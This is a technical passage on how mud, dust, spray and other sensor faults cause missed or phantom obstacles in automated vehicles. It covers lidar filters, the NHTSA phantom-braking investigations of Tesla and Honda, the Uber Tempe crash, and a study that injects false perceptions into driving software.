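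Studies from 2026 have begun to test the effect of restoration on driving perception more directly, but *UDA-Restoration* (2026) still calls it under-researched because most papers score only how closely the restored image resembles the original. *REVIVE* (2026), which deals with vandalised cameras, ran an object detector on its restored images. The detector found 96.7% of the objects when the restoration used a clean reference image aligned with the damaged one, but only 21.4% when it used a simple filter. The paper would allow the filter only where a quality check predicts better detection. The higher figure depends on already having a clean image of the scene, which wouldn't show a pedestrian who arrived after it was taken. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) studies the use of earlier frames to repair images for models that go straight from camera images to driving actions, with a setting in which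 only the current frame is degraded. Mud that stays on the lens for many minutes is harder to handle this way because it obscures the earlier frames too.

Better data would help in testing image restoration. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) provides a camera health score and 600 degraded video clips, made by applying 12 kinds of degradation at five levels to 10 clean clips. Because the corruption is synthetic, each degraded frame matches its clean version pixel for pixel, which was not possible with Valeo's row of cameras. A decisive test of restoration would place people and vehicles behind the obscured patch and count how many appear in the restored image.

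### Mississippi State: turning to look

Off-road vehicles encounter mud far more often than cars do, and researchers at Mississippi State University have studied the problem in these vehicles. In *Towards clearer paths*, Harvel (2024) chained three networks that detect whether an image is obscured, mark the obscured regions, and restore them. Kutch (2024) worked on the second step in *Beyond clear paths*. Real images of obscured lenses are scarce in off-road settings too, so Kutch trained on synthetic dirt in varied visual styles and tested on a new set of natural occlusions, which is a harder test than using synthetic dirt from the same generator.

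The Automotive Research Center's *Adaptive Trajectory Planning in Response to Partial Loss of Sensor Data* describes a joint project with the University of Michigan that finished in June 2024. The project's camera software tries to fill in only small occlusions. When a lidar is partly blocked, the software estimates which directions the sensor has lost and marks the space there as unknown instead of reconstructing it. The planner then steers so that the working part of the lidar sweeps across that space.

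In the project's demonstration, the vehicle must pass through openings in two walls, one behind the other. With a clean lidar, it sees the first opening at once and drives towards it. With part of the lidar blocked, it cannot see the opening, but the map records that area as unseen instead of as wall or free ground. The vehicle starts along a curve that brings the area into view, finds the opening and turns towards it. By then the opening may be in the blocked sector again, so the vehicle relies on the map it has built along the way. As it passes through, the unblocked sector scans the second wall and detects the next opening. The team tested the system in simulation and on Polaris MRZR off-road vehicles, and reports that it navigated more reliably.

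A car in a traffic lane has little room to curve, but it can expose the hidden cyclist by changing speed. If the car halves its speed three seconds before the crossing point, the angle to the cyclist falls from 27 degrees to 14 within two seconds, and the cyclist comes out from behind the mud.

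## Dust, spray and snow that lidar and radar report as obstacles

Mud on a lidar's window blocks part of its view. Lidar can also report an obstacle on an empty road, often because of dust, spray or snow in the air. One of the best-documented early cases was instead caused by a small error in a car's estimate of its own tilt. The car's engineers had to find a way to discard false points without discarding real rocks, a problem that also arises with airborne particles.

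### Stanley's phantom obstacles

On 8 October 2005, a driverless Volkswagen called Stanley won a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Stanford University's team had built the car with five laser scanners on the roof, tilted down at the road. Each scanner measured 181 distances per scan. The software sorted the points into a grid and marked a cell as occupied if two nearby points differed in height by more than a set limit, as drivable if it contained points but no such pair, and as unknown if it contained no points.

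The scanners measured the ground up to 30 metres ahead. At that distance, an error of half a degree in the car's estimated tilt moves a point up or down by 26 centimetres. The same flat ground could appear at different heights in two scans, and the software recorded a step. With the limit for height differences set at 15 centimetres, the software classed as obstacles 12.6% of the ground that the team knew to be drivable. Some of these phantom obstacles were large enough to force the car off the road. Equipment precise enough to prevent the errors would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

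The team noticed that the false steps were larger when more time had passed between the two scans, because the error in the car's estimated position and tilt drifts. They modelled this drift as random, so that the variance of the height difference grows in proportion to the elapsed time:

$$\sigma^2(\Delta t)=c\,\Delta t$$

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the standard deviation *σ* is 5 centimetres after a tenth of a second. After a second it is √10 times as large, or about 16 centimetres. On flat ground, drift alone would produce a step of 20 centimetres or more in about one in 16,000 pairs of points scanned a tenth of a second apart, and in about one in five pairs scanned a second apart. Such a step is therefore strong evidence of a rock at the shorter interval but very weak evidence at the longer one. Stanley's software replaced the fixed limit with a probability test that took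 the elapsed time into account for this reason.

To set the constants in this test, a person drove the car over ground free of obstacles. The software labelled the strip the car had covered as drivable and a stripe on each side as obstacle, then adjusted the constants to fit those labels. On separate test data, the false-positive rate fell from 12.6% to 0.002%, while the share of the side stripes marked as obstacle fell only from 22.6% to 22.0%. Raising the height limit would have lowered both figures, so the small change in the second suggests that the new test removed false obstacles without missing many real ones. The check is rough, because most of the ground in the side stripes was also flat and nobody had labelled the real obstacles there individually.

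The model allowed for gradual drift but not for wrong time stamps. Stanley's laser data stalled 17 times during the race, for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds. The software then gave the scans the wrong times, matched them to the wrong car positions, and added phantom obstacles to the map. Stanley swerved significantly four times. Once it drove briefly on the bank beside the road, and once it swerved on an open lake bed with no obstacles. The errors slowed the car but never endangered it.

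The team gave Stanley's camera a more limited role. Its range was often 70 metres, compared with about 22 for the lasers, but it could affect only the car's speed, not its steering. If the camera software found no drivable corridor within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 miles an hour, at which the lasers could detect an obstacle in time for the car to avoid it. A false alarm from the camera therefore delayed the car slightly and could not make it swerve.

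### Why a cloud returns an echo

Lidar registers a point when enough light comes back, whether or not the light comes from a solid surface. A cloud of dust over a road can therefore produce points at different heights, the pattern Stanley's test used to detect obstacles.

When a surface fills the laser beam, its echo weakens with the square of its distance. Droplets 5 metres away that intercept 1% of the beam therefore return about as much light as an equally reflective car at 50 metres. If the cloud is slightly thicker, or the car is black, the cloud returns the stronger echo. Many lidars can be set to keep only the strongest echo in each direction. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* explains that a snow particle causes a wrong detection when its echo exceeds that of the real background. A lidar set this way then records a false point at the snowflake and no point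 on the car behind it, which contributes to both a phantom obstacle and a missed one.

Particles close to the sensor interfere most. *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021) tested two automotive lidars with artificial dust clouds, some of them 6 metres away, and found that more distant clouds returned less scattered light. In *IDSOR*, Yan and Bengtsson (2026) simulated many rates of rain and snow and fitted a curve to the distances of the false returns. The curve puts the average false return about 5 metres from the sensor and roughly nine in ten within 10 metres. A vehicle has very little time to check a reported obstacle at that distance.

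Dust, exhaust and spray form plumes, which are harder to tell from solid objects than the scattered points that falling snow usually produces. A plume of tyre spray is roughly as wide as the vehicle producing it and moves along the road at about the same speed. A neural network trained to find vehicles in point clouds detects compact groups of points of about that size, so it can classify the plume as a vehicle. Averaging over several frames doesn't remove the plume, because the tyres keep producing spray while the road is wet.

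Spray on a motorway can look like an oncoming vehicle, and *Towards Robust 3D Object Detection In Rainy Conditions* (2023) warns that in extreme cases an automated vehicle could swerve to avoid it. *Detection of Condensed Vehicle Gas Exhaust in LiDAR Point Clouds* (Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues, 2022) describes how, in cold weather, water vapour in exhaust condenses behind a car and produces phantom objects in ordinary city traffic.

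### One spray plume, two lidars

Walz, Bijelic and colleagues argue in the Mercedes-Benz-led study *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) that spray deserves more attention than fog or blizzards because it needs only a wet road. They estimate that North America and Europe have enough rain for spray on about 100 days a year, compared with about a dozen occurrences each of dense fog and blizzards.

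A car fitted with nozzles, a pump and a 100-litre tank made the tests repeatable. In the moving tests, this car overtook the test vehicle and cut in front of it, driving at 70 kilometres an hour when the test vehicle drove at 60, or at 100 when it drove at 80. The test vehicle had two lidars on its roof. One was a Velodyne HDL64, whose whole housing rotates and throws water off. The other was a VLP32C, whose moving parts spin behind a fixed cover, which had no cleaning system.

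The rotating lidar detected the car in front at every distance, but it also recorded a tail of false points behind the car, 13.5 metres long at 60 kilometres an hour and 22 metres long at 100. The object detector found phantom objects in this tail, and in the slower test it found them in every frame when the car was 16 to 24 metres ahead. The lidar with the fixed cover produced far fewer phantoms, but only because a film of water blocked nearly all of its view, and the detector often missed the real car.

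In a second test, the spraying car was parked 10 metres in front of the test vehicle and sprayed coarse and fine droplets. The detection scores below are average precision, which combines missed objects and false alarms into one number. The looser score counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least 50%, and the stricter score requires 70%.

| Lidar and conditions | Average number of points | Looser score | Stricter score |
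|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating housing, clear | 4,993 | 100% | 100% |
| Rotating housing, coarse spray | 5,219 | 100% | 77.1% |
| Rotating housing, fine spray | 5,480 | 96.2% | 25.0% |
| Fixed cover, clear | 2,015 | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed cover, coarse spray | 1,001 | 90.9% | 77.6% |
| Fixed cover, fine spray | 128 | 17.8% | 15.5% |

In fine spray, the detector using the rotating lidar still found the car but located it inaccurately, because points from the plume blended with those from the car. The fixed-cover lidar lost 94% of its points (96% in the paper's conclusion). Walz and colleagues suggest that fine drops stay on the cover, while large ones run off and take some of the water with them.

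The number of points is therefore a poor measure of how well a lidar is working. In spray, the rotating lidar returned more points, but its data got worse. A check for missing points alone would detect the blinded lidar but miss the one reporting false points.

The test vehicle's radar, mounted in the radiator grille, tracked the car ahead throughout, though Walz and colleagues judged this from the recordings and did not measure it in detail. They also cite earlier work on radar for mines to support the view that airborne particles scatter almost no signal back at 77 gigahertz. Dust and spray in the air are therefore mainly a problem for lidar, although radar has other sources of false targets.

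### Dirt on the cover

Fog droplets in the air can add false points to a lidar's data, while a film of them on the sensor's cover mostly removes real points. Waymo's *A fog blog* (2021) describes San Francisco fog thick enough to leave tiny droplets on the sensors.

How much range a film costs depends on the sensor. Suppose that the film lets through a fraction *τ* of the power. The signal crosses it twice, on the way out and on the way back, so the echo falls to *τ*² of its former strength. A lidar echo from a large surface weakens with the square of distance, and a radar echo from an object such as a car weakens with the fourth power. If the sensor needs the same minimum echo as before, the new maximum ranges are

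$$R_{\text{lidar}}=\tau R_0,\qquad R_{\text{radar}}=\sqrt{\tau}\,R_0$$

where *R*₀ is each sensor's range with a clean cover. A film that passes half the power halves the lidar's range but leaves the radar with 71% of its own. If only a tenth gets through, the lidar keeps 10% of its range and the radar 32%. These are ideal figures that ignore losses in the air and light that the film scatters. The same dirt also rarely has the same *τ* for both sensors. A thin layer of dry mud can stop a laser beam completely and let most radio waves pass. Liquid water absorbs radar signals strongly and solid ice does so far less, so wet mud or melting ice over a radar is usually worse than the same layer when dry or frozen.

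*Contaminations on lidar sensor covers* (2022) tested how dew, dirt, artificial dirt, foam, water and oil on the covers of two lidars affected the sensors. Dew, foam or a full coat of artificial dirt completely blinded the single-beam lidar, and dew almost blinded the spinning automotive lidar. Dew, foam and artificial dirt also reflected some of the laser light straight back from the cover. Software can recognise these reflections as dirt because they come from a distance of almost zero. Different substances produced different combinations of effects, which could help a vehicle work out what is on the cover and whether wiping will remove it.

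Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of long-term sensor wear in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, a study for the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. They put treated acrylic sheets in front of lidars and counted the points on a target car about 13 metres away. They used sandblasting to imitate scratches and pitting, and silicone sealant to imitate tree sap.

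| Lidar | Treatment of the sheet | Points without it | Points with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 beams | Heavy sandblasting | 2,050 | 62 |
| Solid-state | Light tint | 495 | 172 |
| Solid-state | Light sealant | 495 | 428 |
| Solid-state | Medium sealant | 495 | 454 |
| Solid-state | Heavy sealant | 495 | 303 |

Heavy sandblasting removed 97% of the points. A car at 13 metres is still recognisable from the remaining 62, but the number of points on an object falls with the square of its distance. At 50 metres, the clean lidar would record about 140 points on the car and the scratched one about four, or fewer if the weaker echoes are not detected. A damaged lidar can therefore look adequate when tested on a nearby object.

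More points came back through the medium layer of sealant than through the light one, so the damage doesn't always increase with the amount of material. Each count comes from a single snapshot, so some of the difference may be chance, but Stowe and colleagues observed that a blob of sealant can act as a lens and strengthen the return.

To test radar, the researchers coated plastic panels with materials such as asphalt, epoxy and spruce needles, because car radars often sit behind a plastic bumper where debris collects. Across the study, road grime and improper repairs significantly reduced the sensors' range and the number of points they returned. In tests of complete cars, degraded sensors caused some driver-assistance functions to shut down, made others perform worse, and had no effect on the rest. Several manufacturers told the researchers that their systems switch off if a health check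 finds degraded performance, and the limited vehicle tests supported this, particularly for collision warning and automatic braking.

Researchers have studied radar soiling less than camera or lidar soiling. Possenti and colleagues found comparatively little research on radar faults of any kind. Their toolkit includes 26 routines for simulating these faults, with four levels of severity, so that engineers can test detection methods without soiling a real radar.

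### Deleting the snow

Software can remove many false points before the object detector uses them. The simplest filters rely on the fact that snowflakes are isolated, while points on a solid surface have close neighbours. Dynamic radius outlier removal (DROR), a common method of this kind, adjusts for the fact that a lidar's beams spread out with distance. With beams 0.2 degrees apart and settings chosen for illustration, it works as follows:

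1. Take a point and calculate its range from the lidar.
2. Calculate the gap between neighbouring beams at that range. It is 3.5 centimetres at 10 metres and 35 centimetres at 100 metres.
3. Draw a sphere around the point with a radius of three gaps, so about 10 centimetres at the shorter range and a metre at the longer one.
4. Count the other points inside the sphere.
5. Delete the point if there are fewer than three.

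The filter usually deletes a snowflake 10 metres away, because it rarely has three neighbours within 10 centimetres, but keeps a point on a car door at that range, which has several neighbours in the same row. Without the adjustment in step 2, a 10-centimetre sphere would contain no neighbours at 100 metres, and the filter would delete almost everything there.

The adjusted filter can still delete a real object. Many lidars have much larger gaps between rows of points than between points in the same row. On a Velodyne VLP-16, the rows are 2 degrees apart, which is 3.5 metres at a range of 100 metres. At that range, at most one row hits a standing person, leaving one or two points. The filter deletes these points as if they were snow, because each has fewer than three neighbours. A pole is even more likely to be deleted, because it is so narrow that each row leaves at most one point on it.

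Yan and Bengtsson found this kind of loss when they added simulated rain of 50 millimetres an hour to VLP-16 lidar data from an experimental railway crossing in Sweden. DROR removed most of the rain and kept a car and three pedestrians, but it also removed parts of the signal towers beside the track. DSOR, a related filter that compares each point's average distance from its nearest neighbours with a limit that depends on range, removed the towers completely.

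Their own filter, IDSOR, also uses the brightness of each echo, since rain and snow near the sensor usually return weak ones. It first calculates a general limit *T* on the average distance between a point and its neighbours. It then lowers the limit for dim points at ranges where false returns are common:

$$T_i=s\,T\,(1-\alpha_i h_i)$$

Here *h_i* runs from 0 for the brightest echo in the scan to 1 for no echo at all, and *α_i* is close to 1 where the curve of false returns is high and close to 0 far away. The constant *s* sets how strict the whole filter is. The filter keeps a point if its average distance from its neighbours is less than *T_i*.

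Suppose that *sT* is 1 metre and that the weather severity setting makes *α* equal to 0.69 at a range of 5 metres. At that range, the filter keeps a dim point with *h* = 0.95 only if its neighbours are within 34 centimetres on average, and a bright point with *h* = 0.2 only if they are within 86 centimetres. At 40 metres, *α* is practically zero, so the limit is 1 metre however dim the echo is. The filter can therefore apply a tight limit to nearby snow and a looser one to dark objects far away. In the Swedish data, it kept most of the track and the towers.

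Yan and Bengtsson also compared the filters on a real snow recording from the Winter Adverse Driving dataset, in which people had labelled every point. Recall is the share of snow points that a filter removes, and precision is the share of removed points that are snow.

| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DROR | 87% | 87% |
| DSOR | 83% | 93% |
| DDIOR | 47% | 97% |
| IDSOR | 91% | 93% |

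DDIOR, an earlier filter that also uses brightness, removed the most snow, but more than half of the points it deleted belonged to real objects. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DDIOR because Yan and Bengtsson tuned the other filters for the task but used DDIOR's published settings. They tested the filters only on falling snow, in a single sequence of 170,882 points.

Even IDSOR's scores leave room for dangerous errors. In a scan with 10,000 snow points, IDSOR would remove 9,300 of them along with about 920 real points. Losing real points scattered over walls and parked cars would matter little, but if 10 of the 920 were all the points on a distant pedestrian, the pedestrian would disappear from the scan and precision would hardly change. For safety, counting the whole objects lost at each distance would be more informative than counting points.

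Neural networks can learn more complicated patterns, but they need labelled examples, and labelling snow point by point is slow. *LIORNet* (Park and Shim, 2026) generates the labels automatically. It first marks a point as possible snow if its echo is weak, then removes the mark if the point has a measurable reflectivity, lies on the edge of a structure, or has many close neighbours. A network trains on the resulting labels, and the paper reports that it is faster and more accurate than existing filters on two winter driving datasets.

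The rule about neighbours makes sense for snow but could fail with spray or dust. A thick plume also produces many points close together, so the program would label parts of it as a real object and train the network to keep them. Methods for plumes therefore use other clues. Piroli and colleagues look for exhaust in the area behind each vehicle where it would come out, then track where the cloud could have drifted. *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data* (2023) describes 16,565 lidar scans that researchers labelled by hand for spray. These scans contain about four spray points for every nine on vehicles.

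*Towards Robust 3D Object Detection In Rainy Conditions* uses radar targets to filter out phantom objects that remain after a network has removed the spray points it recognises. Radar works through spray, but the filter may also remove real obstacles that the radar misses. Stowe and colleagues drove towards a parked car while weaving within the lane. In the run at 35 miles an hour, one clean long-range radar never tracked the car, so a filter that deleted every lidar object without a matching radar target would have deleted it.

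### Driverless mine trucks

Filters are also hard to test in dust, because a dust cloud can't be reproduced exactly. In *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Factors on Obstacle Detection and Avoidance*, Carruth, Goodin and colleagues therefore combined tests of a real off-road vehicle with a simulator that models how laser light interacts with rain and dust. The simulator records the true position of every obstacle, so they could trace an error from the point cloud to the map and then to the planned path. They set their lidar to report only the strongest echo, which can come from the dust instead of the obstacle behind it.

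Driverless haul trucks in open-pit mines routinely encounter dust raised by their own wheels and by other vehicles. They follow mapped roads by satellite positioning and use sensors such as lidar and radar to look for obstacles. When a truck detects something in its path, which may be only dust, it stops until a person confirms that the way is clear. That person may be a field worker who goes to look or a controller, who can be hundreds of kilometres from the mine.

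Stopping for every doubtful object is more practical in a mine than on a public road. Mines restrict access to the area where the trucks work, so an inattentive driver is less likely to run into the back of a stopped truck, and the main cost is lost production. Waiting also helps to distinguish dust from a solid object, although it does not help with mud on a camera lens. Once the truck has stopped, its wheels raise no more dust, and the cloud drifts away or settles while a rock stays where it is.

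The controller typically works from a map of the mine that shows the roads and each truck's position and status. An alert on this map can show where a truck has detected an object, but it is not independent evidence, because it comes from the same perception system that may have mistaken dust for a rock. A camera on the truck helps if the dust is thin enough to see through. Otherwise the controller can wait, ask somebody nearby over the radio, or send a field worker. The field worker has the best view but must approach a very large truck that is about to move again.

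How carefully people check depends partly on how often they have to do it. If a controller handles 40 stops a shift and one stop in 5,000 involves a real obstacle, the controller would meet a real obstacle about once in 125 shifts. Someone who cleared every truck to proceed without looking would be right 99.98% of the time, would get the trucks moving sooner than a careful colleague, and could go months without a visible mistake. Experiments on visual search have repeatedly found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they are trying to find them.

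A mine can make this less likely by having the truck wait for the dust to settle and scan again before it alerts anyone. The controller then sees fewer stops, and a larger share of them are for real obstacles. The mine can also require the controller to record the evidence that the road was clear, and have the truck restart slowly with its obstacle detection still on. A stronger dust filter would also reduce stops, but if it deleted the points on a real obstacle, the truck would not stop and the controller would have no alert to check.

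## Braking for obstacles that are not there

A driverless mine truck that stops for a dust cloud mostly loses time. A car on a motorway has traffic behind it. When it slows for a phantom obstacle, the driver behind needs a moment to react, and the gap between the two cars shrinks in the meantime. If the first car loses speed Δ*v*, and the second driver brakes in exactly the same way but *τ* seconds later, the gap shrinks by

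$$\Delta s=\Delta v\,\tau$$

Suppose a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there and slows from 70 to 50 miles an hour, a loss of 9 metres a second. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by 13 metres. A driver following one second behind at 70 miles an hour has 31 metres, which is enough. But if the first car braked to a stop, the gap would shrink by 47 metres, and the driver behind would have to brake harder than the first car or steer around it. The danger therefore depends largely on how much speed the car loses before the driver or the software cancels the braking.

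### Tesla: shadows on a sunny road

On 16 February 2022, the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) counts 354 complaints in nine months, among about 416,000 cars. Owners reported that their cars braked at highway speed with Tesla's Autopilot driver assistance on, which they called phantom braking. It often happened without warning and sometimes repeatedly on one drive. In a letter to Tesla on 4 May, NHTSA (2022) put the number of reports at 758.

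The agency closed the case more than four years later, on 29 June 2026, without requiring anything of Tesla. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing document, lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla's own records, with no crashes and no injuries. (It also gives 314 complaints for the opening date, 40 fewer than the agency counted at the time.)

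Typically, the car lost 10 to 20 miles an hour in one to three seconds. The deceleration ranged from 1.5 metres per second squared, which is mild slowing, to 9, which is close to an emergency stop. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane that could explain the braking, and they usually pressed the accelerator to override it. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not come to a halt. NHTSA rated the hazard as low mainly for these reasons. The agency adds that closing the case does not rule out a safety defect.

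Many drivers reported the braking in sunshine and with shadows on the road, and the closing document does not attribute it to dirt, rain or snow. NHTSA also found that some of Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone. A link would make sense, because a shadow can look like an object to a camera but returns no radar echo. However, the agency does not name a cause.

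The complaint figures also do not measure how often the cars braked. Complaints rose at times of publicity, including a Tesla recall and the opening of the investigation. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, yet the total more than doubled between mid-February and early May. That jump more likely came from owners hearing about the investigation than from the updates making the problem worse. The figures later fell to 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Fading attention is not the obvious explanation for so large a decline, but the figures cannot distinguish it from a real drop in unnecessary braking.

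### Honda: emergency braking

The Tesla complaints concern cruise control and the steering features built on it. Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that monitors for an imminent collision even when a person is driving. Five days after opening the Tesla case, NHTSA opened one on automatic emergency braking in Hondas. Its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) lists 278 complaints, six crashes and six injury incidents among an estimated 1,732,000 cars (2017–2019 CR-Vs and 2018–2019 Accords).

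NHTSA upgraded the Honda case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, on 15 April 2024 and added models up to 2022. By then it had 1,294 complaints, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related, including those from Honda's own records and excluding duplicate vehicles. CBT News, a trade publication for car dealers, reports 2,876 complaints, counted the same way.

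Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking or called it normal. NHTSA did not treat either explanation as sufficient and asked Honda for the system's false-positive rate and ROC curve, which researchers also use to measure the threshold trade-off. According to American Honda's reply, the agency also asked how the software handled false targets, how far a sensor could be out of alignment before the car logged a fault, and whether other cars' radars could interfere. Honda's technical answers are confidential.

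In July 2026, Honda publicly attributed unexpected braking in some of the cars to software rather than weather. Its recall manager, Blank (2026), told dealers in *Product Update* that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration in certain 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs, and that new braking software would correct it. No parts were needed. The service bulletin, American Honda's *Product Update* (2026), gives the same cause but does not specify the software error. Honda has not given this explanation for the later models under investigation. Neither notice mentions the investigation, so it remains unclear whether the agency will consider the update a sufficient remedy.

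A smaller investigation concerns the Honda Insight and Passport. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 17 January 2025 (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). Honda knew of 412 reports, according to the agency's summary in *Forward Collision Avoidance*. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* lists the analysis as still pending in December 2025, with no recall.

| | Tesla Model 3 and Y | Honda CR-V and Accord | Honda Insight and Passport |
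|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 695,000 | 1,732,000 at opening, more models added later | 295,125 |
| Complaints or reports | 1,182 to the agency | 1,294 to the agency | 412 known to Honda |
| Alleged crashes | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| Alleged injuries | 0 | 93 incidents | 2 |
| Cause | Not established; shadows and the loss of radar suspected | Software, according to Honda, in some older models; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
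| Latest known step | Closed June 2026 without action | Engineering analysis opened April 2024; software update July 2026 | Engineering analysis pending in December 2025 |

About 2.4% of the CR-V and Accord complaints to the agency alleged a crash. At that rate, about 28 of the Tesla complaints would have alleged one, but none did. The most likely reason is a difference in the type of braking. Emergency braking is designed to be hard, and it can happen in dense traffic while a person is driving and does not expect the automation to act. Publicity may also have led more Tesla owners to complain about mild incidents.

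Dirt may have contributed to some of these thousands of reported incidents. A driver on a clear road does not see a film on the radar cover, and a splash can dry or wash off before a mechanic looks at the car. But the investigations give no evidence that soiled sensors were a common cause. They document the effects of phantom braking in traffic, regardless of why it happens. A separate investigation of Tesla, into crashes in glare, fog and dust, concerns obstacles that the software missed.

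### Waiting for confirmation

The obvious remedy for phantom braking is to make the software wait until it is surer. The price is paid when the obstacle is real. Take the hardest case, an obstacle that comes into view at exactly the distance the car needs to stop, *v*²/2*a* for speed *v* and braking *a*. If the car first waits *τ* seconds, it uses up *vτ* of that distance and hits the obstacle at

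$$v_{\text{impact}}=\sqrt{2\,a\,v\,\tau}$$

The table applies this to a car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour that brakes at 7 metres per second squared. For illustration, the last column assumes that phantoms from random sensor noise last 0.2 seconds on average and have the same chance of vanishing at every moment.

| Wait before braking | Speed at impact with a real obstacle | Random phantoms that still cause braking |
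|---|---|---|
| None | 0 km/h | 100% |
| 0.1 seconds | 23 km/h | 61% |
| 0.2 seconds | 33 km/h | 37% |
| 0.5 seconds | 52 km/h | 8% |
| 1 second | 74 km/h | 0.7% |

Waiting half a second to confirm an obstacle before braking eliminates most random phantoms, but if the obstacle is real and close, the delay turns a near miss into a serious crash. If the obstacle is much further away, the car can wait just as long and only has to brake harder, so long sensor range makes it safer to wait for confirmation.

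The last column does not apply to mud, which is still on the lens after a second. When the lens is muddy, waiting longer delays braking for real obstacles without preventing the false stop.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that a waiting rule can be dangerous. On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The night was clear and dry, and the sensors were working. They detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict her path.

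The software detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, so that the software could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. The operator was looking at a phone. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds remained. Uber had also programmed the car not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

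Based on the speeds in the report, braking at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the start of the pause would have cut the impact speed to about 17 miles an hour, if the brakes had reached full force immediately. The pause therefore probably made the crash much worse, but it did not cause the emergency, since the classification errors had already used up 4.4 seconds. The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Uber later removed the pause.

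A car can brake gently while it checks whether an obstacle is real. In the example in the table, a car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared during a one-second check, then fully, hits the obstacle at 61 kilometres an hour instead of 74. If the alarm is false, it has lost about 7 kilometres an hour, less than in the typical Tesla complaint. Stanley worked similarly in 2005, when a doubtful camera reading could slow the car but not steer it. The gain is modest, however, and drivers would soon switch the system off if it often braked on a clear road. The US standard for automatic emergency braking, issued in 2024, tests for both failure to brake and needless braking.

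### Putting false objects into the software

Researchers can simulate the same scene with and without a phantom obstacle to see what difference it makes, which complaints cannot show. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues built a framework for this, first released in October 2025 and described in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They use "hallucination" for any false perception that the driving software accepts as real. In their opening example, an insect on the lens of a rear camera appeared on a car's 360-degree display as a giant fly beside the vehicle.

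The framework does not simulate the insect or the lens. It changes the list of objects that the perception system passes to the control software:

1. A driving simulator supplies the true positions of all vehicles.
2. A filter removes those that the car could not see, and an error model adds ordinary sensor inaccuracy.
3. The injection module adds, deletes, moves or delays objects in the list.
4. The control software uses the altered list to set the throttle and brakes.

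The new framework can produce phantom objects, unlike some earlier methods, which could only distort or delete objects already in the scene. Because it works on the object list, it does not depend on any particular sensor.

In the test scene, the automated car started 250 metres from a junction without traffic lights and had to cross a one-way street. Five cars with right of way were travelling along that street at up to 54 kilometres an hour. The automated car's control software predicted gaps in the traffic, chose the nearest one it could reach, and adjusted its speed to arrive in the middle of it. Nascimento and colleagues ran the scene 8,695 times without hallucinations and 9,661 times with the injection module switched on. They recorded collisions and the smallest distance between the automated car and any crossing car.

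The table gives the collision odds for each type of hallucination relative to the runs without any. The last column converts these odds into approximate collision rates, using a baseline rate of 1.3% inferred from the published statistics.

| Hallucination | What the control software receives | Relative collision odds | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One real car is absent | 5.20 | 6.4% |
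| Blind region | All cars in a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide are absent | 4.92 | 6.0% |
| Angular drift | Cars appear rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| Phantom | A car that does not exist is present | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| Latency | Positions arrive 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 | 2.3% |
| Linear drift | Cars appear nearer to the junction or further from it | 1.46 (not significant) | 1.9% |

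The blind region comes closest to mud on a sensor that the vehicle has not noticed, because nothing marks the hidden sector as unknown.

Overall, the odds of a collision were about three times as high with the module on, but this average understates the effect of a lasting fault. In half of the test conditions, the software decided at the start of each run whether to inject a hallucination for the whole run, using one of five probabilities between 1% and 50%. If the runs were spread evenly over those probabilities, only about 18% of them contained a hallucination. The collision rate across all runs in these conditions was about 4.8%, which implies that roughly one in five runs with a hallucination ended in a collision.

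The distance results are harder to accept. In the same conditions, the average smallest distance was 1.73 metres shorter than the baseline of 8.62 metres. If hallucinations in 18% of the runs had caused the whole difference, each would have had to shorten the distance by about 9.5 metres, more than the entire baseline distance. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs, perhaps the extra computing time when the module was on. The collision results are as one would expect if the hallucinations were responsible. They were no worse than the baseline when the probability of a hallucination was 1% or 5%, and rose to 8.5 times the baseline odds at 50%.

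The collision odds depended heavily on details of the scene. Rotating the perceived cars 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while rotating them to the left had no significant effect. Adding or deleting the first car in the stream multiplied the odds by six, but doing the same with the third car cut them to a quarter of the baseline. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, and one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. These delays affected everything the control software received, so they are more severe than a rule that only postpones braking, but the result is consistent with the Tempe crash.

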